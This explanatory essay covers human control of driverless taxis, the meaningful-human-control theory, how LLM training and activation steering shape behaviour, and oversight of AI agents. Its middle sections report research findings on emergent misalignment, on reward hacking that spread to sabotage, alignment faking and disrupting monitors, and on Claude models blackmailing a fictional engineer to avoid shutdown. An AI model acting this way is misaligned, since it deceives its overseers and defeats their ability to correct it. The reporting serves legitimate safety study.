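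Tesla goes further by letting staff drive a car themselves as a last resort, for example to move one that is stuck in a bad position, according to its letter to Markey. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used this only in training.

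Low speeds make sense for remote driving because of the delay between the car and the operator. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 9 metres in that time at 110 km/h, but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h). The companies' usual one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500.

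Delay matters less for advice, because the car keeps driving itself while it waits. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo told Markey that the whole exchange, including the time a person needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds". A car on a motorway would travel 92 metres in three seconds, so remote staff can't prevent a collision that is about to happen, and Waymo doesn't ask them to. At the start of 2026, one of its cars braked but still hit a student in Santa Monica, who had minor injuries. The remote agent acted after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

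None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their staff help, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the time its agents spend helping. It has about 70 agents on duty at any time, for around 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 agent hours a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. If the cars cover four million miles a week at an average of 20 mph, they drive for 200,000 hours, and agents could be helping for at most about 6 percent of that time. The true share is probably much lower, since Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers.

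Waymo's agents don't have standby control in Frankfurt's sense, because they don't continuously watch the cars and so can't notice a mistake and step in. They depend on the car's software to detect its own uncertainty, send a useful question and show enough of the scene for them to answer it. The job is less boring than Vasquez's was, because agents work only when there is something to decide. But if the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it sends no question, and nobody finds out until later.

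Having the car ask a person for help doesn't always work either. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was flashing red lights and had extended its stop arms, so drivers in both directions had to wait. The car asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

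The agent had plenty of time because the car was standing still. The agent probably had an American driving licence and saw a current picture, though Markey's office wondered about both. The agent was in Michigan rather than in the Philippines, where Waymo has about half its remote staff, and the usual delay to Waymo's American centres is less than a fifth of a second. The agent either didn't see the signals or didn't understand them, and investigators haven't yet determined why.

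Waymo's cars can reject advice, which the company presents as an important protection. This protects against bad advice only when the car has better information than the person giving it. It probably works well when an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, because the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin, though, the car had requested a fact it couldn't determine itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

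Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. But unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars. In October 2025, after an earlier incident, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, and judged it likely that there had been other incidents. In December, a month before the Austin incident, the company recalled 3,067 cars to update their software.

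### Tracking and tracing

Nobody is ready to brake a driverless taxi on an ordinary trip, so nobody controls it if control requires that readiness. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a broader view of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Santoni de Sio and colleagues apply the theory to cars, and want people and institutions to stay in control of driving, though not necessarily directly.

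The theory adapts Fischer and Ravizza's account of what Sally does when she guides the car. On that account, roughly, a person guides an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines:

1. **Tracking.** The system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant human reasons, and change when they change.
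2. **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system has to understand what it can do, and understand their own moral responsibility for it.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, use a thermometer to explain tracking. The mercury rises and falls with temperature but not with humidity, so it tracks only temperature. Similarly, a person who takes any better-paid job is tracking money, even if they say they want interesting work. A supervisor who doesn't know the traffic rules would fail the tracing condition, because they couldn't properly understand what the car was doing.

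In Tempe, the car failed to track a reason everyone involved shared, to avoid hitting a person crossing the road. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. Vasquez knew she was supposed to watch, and Uber's engineers knew how the software worked, but it is doubtful whether anyone had both kinds of understanding. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a relevant requirement, that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system.

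Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the tracking condition in 2020 by arranging reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. A proximal reason, such as a driver's intention to brake now, is close to what the car does at that moment. Wanting to arrive safely is more distal, and the reasons behind a traffic law are more distal still. The driver's intentions are usually the most proximal, while those of manufacturers and lawmakers are more distal.

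Someone who drives their own car makes it respond to their proximal reasons. The passenger of a driverless taxi mostly can't, but the taxi still responds to their more distal wish to get to the station, just as Ruth's chauffeur responded to hers. The passenger loses something only if they have proximal reasons that matter to them.

Tracking a person's reasons takes more than agreeing with them, though. Ruth wouldn't control a chauffeur who went to the station whatever she said, even if she wanted to go there. Similarly, a taxi may wait for pedestrians as its passenger wants, but it would also wait if the passenger were in a hurry and wanted it to push through. It responds to the reasons of its designers and of lawmakers, which the passenger happens to share.

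### What drivers told the Delft researchers

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, tested the two conditions against drivers' experience. They analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who drove Teslas with Autopilot or FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving. They left out four interviews in German. Tesla had warned FSD Beta users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

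To assess tracking, the researchers compared what drivers said about four safety features with Tesla's descriptions of them, and noted whether the drivers felt safe and trusted each feature. More than 80 percent of the mentions of lane keeping and of blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Automatic braking and collision warnings did worse. Some drivers said the car had prevented a crash, while others complained that it braked for no reason or missed debris on the road.

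Drivers were never happy with a feature that failed to do what Tesla said it would. But a feature could also annoy or frighten them while doing what Tesla intended, when the car's behaviour tracked the manufacturer's reasons but not the driver's. For example, one car braked hard for a vehicle that was turning about 200 metres ahead and would easily have cleared the road. Another kept to its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked cars.

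Some people clearly gained control from the technology. One driver, who had no peripheral vision on the right, used the blind-spot display to avoid merging into other cars. The same driver doubted they could get through Atlanta without Autopilot, because the interstate there is so wide and busy.

For tracing, the researchers asked whether drivers stayed alert, kept their hands on the wheel, were ready to act and accepted responsibility. Thirty-nine people said they drove with both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they used one. One driver rested their hands under the wheel on the highway and jiggled it whenever the car gave a warning. Nineteen explicitly accepted responsibility, including one who expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot.

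Drivers were generally less alert and less ready to act with Autopilot than with FSD Beta. Several said they trusted Autopilot more because it had made fewer mistakes. This matches the earlier calculation, in which people supervise a car less well as it becomes more reliable. The interviews can't show how large the effect is, since the researchers recruited mainly through online Tesla groups and people may not describe their own attention accurately.

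The study is better evidence of what drivers think than of whether they have control. Feeling safe is a poor test of tracking, since the 21 people who hit the obstacle on Victor's test track probably felt safe until the collision. Accepting responsibility is also a poor test of control, because a driver can sincerely agree to answer for a crash they could not have prevented.

### Whose reasons count

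The researchers considered only the reasons of drivers and the manufacturer. A cyclist in the next lane and the city that painted the lane also have reasons. The theory has this difficulty in general, because a car can't respond to everyone's reasons when they conflict. The phrase "the relevant human reasons" therefore means little until somebody has decided which reasons are relevant. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise this question themselves, and note that critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined.

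Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that designers should decide what an automated car ought to do before it drives anywhere. Manufacturers already specify an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather in which a car can drive itself. The researchers want to add a moral domain. Designers would identify the people affected, their reasons and the situations in which those reasons matter, and would keep the car within those limits. People who use AI agents can also set rules in advance. Doing so makes the choices explicit, which is an improvement, but people will mostly have the same disagreements earlier, when they write the rules.

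In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, to find out what should be on such a list. They sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, ranging from operational ones, which concern braking and steering, through tactical and strategic ones to moral ones such as fairness.

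They also showed the experts an everyday case. A car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if it keeps its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast. The opposite lane is empty, but the car may not cross the solid double yellow lines. Each minute behind the cyclist delays the passenger by half a minute.

The passenger wants to overtake. The cyclist probably doesn't want a car close behind or squeezing past, and the authorities painted the lines for safety. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law. The researchers propose letting a car break a traffic rule, within limits, when obeying it strictly would defeat more important values.

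Mecacci and colleagues, from the same Delft group, accept that a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a collision, but they object to programming cars to break the law routinely because human drivers do. Legislators made those rules with some democratic authority, which car companies lack. A human driver who breaks a rule can also explain the decision to a judge, while a programmed exception applies to every car in the fleet. The researchers also doubt that cars will soon be able to judge when an exception is justified.

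On the double yellow lines, their objection seems stronger than the case for flexibility. The passenger gains a few minutes at most, and the designers can't know whether the lane will still be empty beyond the next bend. If the road authority thinks cars should be allowed to pass slow cyclists there, it can change the rule for everybody.

Another reply is that the car should track the reasons that really justify an action, whoever holds them. In 2022 the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp distinguished these reasons from the ones that motivate people, and Suryana and colleagues follow him in their interviews with experts. On this view, the car doesn't have to satisfy a passenger who wants to run a red light. But the view risks leaving people out of human control altogether. A car that always did what was best, and that nobody could influence or switch off, would track the right reasons perfectly.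 It might also meet the tracing condition if one engineer understood it and accepted responsibility for it. Such a car might be very safe, but it would be strange to say that people controlled it.

The theory therefore requires some causal route from people to the car, even if it is long and slow. Regulators sometimes have one. California officials couldn't steer any individual Waymo car, but in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, the state called the cars an "imminent hazard" and took them all off its freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides throughout the United States.

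## Training an AI model as control through a partly known cause

Uber's engineers made their car wait a second before emergency braking, and they could have removed the delay by changing that part of the software. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no such part that developers could change to make it more honest. Its behaviour depends on its weights. Modern models have between a billion and a trillion of them, and nobody can set them by hand to make a model honest. Developers instead choose examples, rewards and written principles, and a training program adjusts the weights to fit.

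### One training update

Training consists of small updates, repeated a great many times. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, an article that treats AI models as systems engineers can learn to control, write one update as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and t counts the updates. The loss, L, measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. When the model is being trained to copy example answers, the loss is high if the model gives those answers a low probability. The gradient, ∇L, gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets how far.

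The developer chooses the examples, the loss, the learning rate and when to stop. The training algorithm then calculates the gradient and the new weights. These calculations don't show how the model will behave in conversation, so the developer has to test the model.

A toy model with a single weight, w, shows how an update can have unintended effects. Suppose that when the model doesn't know an answer, it admits this with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 50 percent when w is 0. The developer trains it on one example of admitting ignorance, with loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the admission. The gradient is −(1 − p), or −0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 0.05 and p to 51.2 percent. Suppose the same weight also affects whether the model refuses to help with a tax return, with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ʷ). The update raises this probability from 50 to 52.5 percent, twice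 the increase in admissions, although the developer's example had nothing to do with tax.

The weights of real models also affect many kinds of answer at once. Developers rely on this because they can't write an example for every question, but it means training can change behaviour they wanted to leave alone.

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that the whole answer gets credit for its score. If a program passes its tests because of a cheat in the last line, the update reinforces the cheat along with the legitimate lines above it. Developers often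 add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, which limits how much a bad reward can change the model but doesn't correct the reward.

Written principles also work through this process. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and write that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". In the sense used here, the control is indirect, because the text affects the weights only through the documents, examples or scores that developers make from it. It can be hard to tell what those scores reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned a constitution into a list of criteria and could adjust how much each one counted, which let them reduce the influence of flattery and demographic bias on the reward. This helps developers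 know what they are rewarding, but they still have to find out what the model learns.

Developers are therefore in much the same position as someone who runs to lift their mood. Developers know that training a model on good answers tends to produce better ones. They can inspect every calculation in an update, but they can't work out from these what else the update will change.

### Emergent misalignment

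In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with people's intentions or interests.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model, one to write secure code and the other to write insecure code for users who wanted it for a harmless educational purpose. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control suggests that training on insecure code is not enough to cause broad misalignment. It seems to matter that the code harms someone who trusted the model, as if the training had taught the model what sort of character would write such code.

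One proposed explanation resembles the toy model. *Follow the Gradient* describes research in which models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad examples developed a similar internal representation of general misalignment. The researchers argued that a model can fit the examples more easily by becoming bad in general than by becoming bad only at code. The effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark published in November 2026, still treats the reason for the spread as an open question.

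The size of the effect is also hard to determine. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that it changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for the length of the answers, most of the rapid recovery that earlier studies had attributed to a little good training disappeared.

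Developers may eventually be able to better predict how narrow fine-tuning will affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity on test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict how aligned the models' answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to prevent misalignment from spreading, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere.

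### When cheating on code spreads

Betley's models learned from bad examples that the researchers had chosen. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a faulty reward could have a similar effect. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating (known as reward hacking), for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They told the model about the cheats, either in its instructions or through specially written documents in its earlier training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors, and pretended to be aligned.

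*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that three remedies worked. The developers could stop the model from cheating, give it varied safety training, or tell it during training that cheating was acceptable. The last remedy, called inoculation prompting, is surprising because the model keeps cheating. It resembles Betley's second control, in which the same insecure code did no wider harm when the user had asked for it.

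The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on four openly available models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that all four learned to cheat under most training settings, even though their instructions described the cheats and prohibited them. But the cheating didn't reliably lead to other misconduct.

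In another version of the experiment, the models learned about the cheats only from documents, and the two Olmo models learned to use the cheats. Golechha and colleagues trained each model twice, changing only the random seed, and then gave the models fictional chances to frame a colleague for an offence or to disrupt a system that would monitor them.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
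|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% |

The evidence is better for the larger model, although the smaller one has the most alarming figure. An Olmo 7B that couldn't cheat during training also drifted towards misconduct, so cheating may not explain all of the 65 percent. Results also differed between runs, which shows that a developer can predict little about the result from the recipe alone.

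Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass them only by cheating. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned elsewhere. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it learned to cheat just as thoroughly but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so this remedy doesn't always work.

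Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this attitude to cheating in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without any remedy.

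The method could influence later training. When the researchers used other documents to link reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat also began to reason more in that way. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks. Even so, the result shows the risk of relying on a model's own statements to check its training. A developer who did so would have concluded that the documents had made the model safer.

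### Examples and reasons

In Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. The table shows how often, on average, versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

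| Additional training | Misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of examples with such reasoning | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The AI behaves well in all of the examples behind the second and third rows, so the improvement from 15 to 3 percent comes from how it explains itself. The last row is more impressive because its examples are much less like the tests. They show an AI advising a person, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better.

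They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and in separate experiments the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well, and another on as many about AI systems choosing badly. The two models differed on questions close to the documents, but not on average in realistic tasks that required them to act. The two results don't contradict each other, because the documents were of different kinds and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training afterwards. But they do show that training a model on stories about good behavior isn't a specific enough method.

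A low rate of misbehavior on a test can also mislead the developer. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. In Shepherd's terms, Anthropic had a high success rate across a narrow set of circumstances. Even the AI's name in a scenario could matter, since Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in a story where the AI wasn't called Claude.

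The effects of training sometimes spread in ways developers want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary programme. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. When the researchers trained only on health conversations, behaviour improved in other fields too. This suggests that developers can use the same tendency to spread that produces emergent misalignment to improve a model's behaviour. The researchers call their work an early proof of concept.

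### Adding a vector to the model's internal state

Developers can also intervene while a model is generating text. Each layer of the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a vector, which is another list of numbers, to the activations without changing the model's weights.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to steer character traits such as flattery. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to make one. The researcher prompts a model to show a trait, then to show its opposite, and discards answers that are incoherent or miss the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers:

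v = average with the trait − average without it

Leaving aside details of scaling, steering then replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If each list had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector v would be (2, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 would turn (1, 4) into (2, 4). A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for traits at different points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors extracted after only 0.22 percent of pretraining already worked, and they still steered the finished model. So the developers' later training didn't create these traits, though it weakened some and made others easier to bring out.

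Steering can work almost as well as fine-tuning. On a personality test, the vectors in *PERSONA* (2026) scored 9.60 and fine-tuning scored 9.61. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), which tested 53 traits in two models, found that a persona vector doesn't always work like a slider. Steering hardly strengthened traits that the models already showed, such as being collaborative. Steering towards two traits at once could leave the model showing much less of either. One model refused to write the examples of "evil" needed to make a vector, but a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked on the original.

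In the graded sense, steering is more direct than training. Training changes the weights, which change the activations, which change the words. Steering skips the first step and changes the activations themselves. Making the steering vector takes several steps, but so does preparing training data. Steering also gives developers more power to intervene, since they can see the effect within seconds and then adjust the vector's strength or remove it. But it is still control through a known cause, and developers still have to learn its side effects, just as people do with a pill that improves mood within minutes when exercise would take months.

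Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They used three open models and 67 behaviours, such as giving concise answers and admitting uncertainty. In each model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours had a vector that reliably changed them. They steered each of these in turn and had another model score all 67. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 to 50 percent of the pairs tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for a random vector.

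Some of the effects of steering are hard to guess. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A common safety check is to see whether a steering vector resembles the one for refusing harmful requests. Ong and colleagues found that a lack of resemblance is no evidence that steering won't affect refusals. Their own method used activations from the unsteered model and correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78 percent of the major side effects it flagged. This makes the route from steering to its effects better known, but still only partly.

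Some researchers combine steering with training. *VSPO* (2026) builds steering into reinforcement learning to make its effect last. Others steer during fine-tuning because this preserves a model's abilities, but *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that they hadn't tested whether steering this way weakens refusals.

### Steering with feedback

A fixed vector changes a model's activations by the same amount whether or not a change is needed. Amo Alonso and Pavone prefer a controller that reads a feature, such as how negative the text is, from the activations and acts only when the reading leaves a range that a person has chosen. It then makes the smallest change that brings the reading back into range. In the examples they report, the controller made Llama-3-8B's text less negative but just as natural, and slowed a robot's movements without causing it to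 fail more of its tasks.

They argue that training can't guarantee good behaviour, because nobody can list in advance every situation where people will use a model. They are right that there is no guarantee, but Anthropic's advice examples show that training can help in situations the examples didn't cover. A controller acts on the situation that arises, but it needs a sensor, which developers fit to labelled examples beforehand. If the sensor misreads an unfamiliar situation, the controller will correct the wrong thing or do nothing. A robot's speed is also much easier to define and measure than honesty. The range limits one feature, and a person still has to know which one to limit.

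### How training and instructions stack

A user controls a chatbot by instruction, much as Ruth controls a chauffeur, but only because developers have trained it to follow instructions. A model that has only been through pretraining treats a request as more text to continue. Moskvoretskii and colleagues couldn't just tell such a model to act maliciously, so they described a malicious character called Alex and had the model continue the text. Later training turns the model into an intermediary, and the user then relies on the developer's causal route with every instruction.

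Instructions can get a model to do much that it wasn't trained to do. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method that gives a model written principles, then has it assess, criticise and revise its own answer. Models followed the principles better with this method, without retraining, even when the principles were quite unlike those in their original training. The method was especially good at reducing rare but serious violations. Developers can also train a model to be easier to instruct. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training question with principles drawn at random from a large pool, so that the model learns to reason from whatever principles it receives, including new ones supplied by the user.

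But an instruction works only to the extent that training has made the model responsive to it. The models at the UK institute learned to cheat even when instructed not to, because cheating earned the reward. Developers can also train a model to respond to some instructions and resist others. The model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained was harder than the comparison model to push into giving bad health advice, but it responded just as well to instructions to be more helpful.

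| Problem | What the user can do by instruction | What the developer can do by training |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | Rephrase it | Teach the model to ask |
| The task has unusual rules | State them | Teach the model to follow rules it hasn't seen before |
| The user is mistaken about what they need | Correct the request, if they notice | Teach the model to point out likely mistakes |
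| The model cheats because cheating earned a reward | Forbid it, perhaps without effect, and check the work | Correct the reward and train again |

Individual users are also unlikely to discover rare faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Someone who has 20 conversations a day will encounter the fault about once every 500 days, and may not recognise it. If the model has a million conversations a day, the fault occurs about 100 times a day, so a developer who samples enough conversations can find it and train against it.

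The developer's correction takes effect only in a later version, and it can't change advice someone has already followed. It may also change how the model responds to instructions users have relied on for months. Someone who learned to phrase requests for the old version may then have to relearn how, like a driver who learned to brake before cars had anti-lock brakes.

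## Overseeing an AI agent at work

A chatbot's user can read its answer before acting on it. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal on its own, using tools such as an email account, so it may have sent thirty emails by the time its user checks on it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group, here called Clara. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. Students, collaborators, journalists and administrators write to her, and some of what they send is confidential. Clara directly controls only what she types, which settings she chooses and what she reads, and everything else reaches her correspondents through the agent.

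### Approving every action

Clara could insist on approving everything before it goes out, but the agent handles dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40, and she needs two minutes to read each message and check the reply, an hour of the agent's work takes her 80 minutes to review. In a 40-hour week she would fall behind by more than 13 hours and have no time for research. At 30 seconds an item, she would need only 20 minutes an hour, but she might well miss that the attachment to a friendly reply is a confidential manuscript.

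She could instead read a summary every Friday. That takes much less time, but by then the emails have gone.

Some mistakes also can't be seen in any single action. Suppose the agent reasonably declines one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the good slots, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students. Clara considers supervising students one of her main duties and would be appalled. It may also be fine to send an unpublished manuscript to one colleague who asks for it, but after half a dozen such emails the manuscript is in circulation. Even with unlimited time, Clara could approve each of these actions on its merits and still get a result she didn't want.

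### What users of coding agents do

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic and are about Claude Code, its coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests.

That doesn't prove they were careless, because if 97 percent of the actions were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved just as many. Anthropic also ran a better test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and one request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. At 40 items an hour, Clara would reach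 50 in an hour and a quarter.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Clara. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes alone don't explain why people got worse. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an AI checker.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, a much higher rate than for single commands. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, the difference suggests that people review more carefully when they get a few large questions instead of hundreds of small ones.

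People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

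Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That would mean they have moved to standby control, which is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Someone who approves every step can correct the agent when it asks, so they have less reason to interrupt. The rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. About a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or a correction, and 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

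Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found signs of some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on complex ones. People seem to supervise less closely when the work is harder to follow, probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

Much of this evidence comes from programming, where people can often undo a mistake. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Clara's agent takes actions like this all day. If half of the 40 items it handles each hour end in a sent message, it does 20 things an hour that she can't take back. Letting an agent run and interrupting when necessary therefore works much better for a programmer than for her.

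### Rules set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that Clara oversee the agent mostly before and after it acts. She can still intervene while it works, but she decides beforehand when it has to involve her.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of an automated machine into five tasks: planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The more the machine does, the harder it is to monitor, so a good supervisor puts more effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterward. The management writer Peter Drucker similarly advised managers to set goals and limits, leave the subordinate to work, and then assess the result.

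But a human assistant learns a lot that nobody writes down. After a year in the group, a good assistant knows that students come first, and Clara can ask whether the assistant understands why that matters. An AI agent with access to ten years of her email might work out much of this too, but she can't rely on it to do so. Baum and colleagues therefore want her to write down what matters in a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content.

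| Part of the agenda | What it settles | What Clara might write |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and what comes first | Answer routine messages within a day, students before journalists |
| Authorisation boundaries | What it may and may not do | Never send unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | What to weigh when no rule settles the case | Supervising students is a central part of my job |
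| Escalation triggers | When to hand a decision back | Ask me before you decline the same student twice |

She can start from her university's confidentiality policy and her duties to students as a supervisor. But her roles can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to the funder, and the agenda should deal with the conflicts she can foresee.

Rules can't cover every case. Suppose Clara tells the agent to decline interview requests from journalists she doesn't know, and an old collaborator writes to her on behalf of a magazine. She didn't think of this exception, and a longer rule would have others. This is why Baum and colleagues want the agenda to include considerations as well as rules. An agent that knows why Clara declines interviews is more likely to recognise a case where the reason doesn't apply.

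The whole procedure works like this:

1. **Specification.** Clara writes the agenda, and perhaps tries it out on simulated messages before the agent touches real ones.
2. **Action.** The agent works within the agenda. Its training should make it responsive to what she wrote, and technical limits should hold even where training fails. For example, the mail system can block attachments to outside addresses. When an escalation trigger applies, the agent hands the decision back to her.
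3. **Inspection.** Clara reads the record of what the agent did and why, looking for patterns as well as single errors. She may discover expectations that she never wrote down, or cases that the agenda left open. Other people may also object to how the agent treated them.
4. **Revision.** She changes the agenda, and the agent works under the new version.

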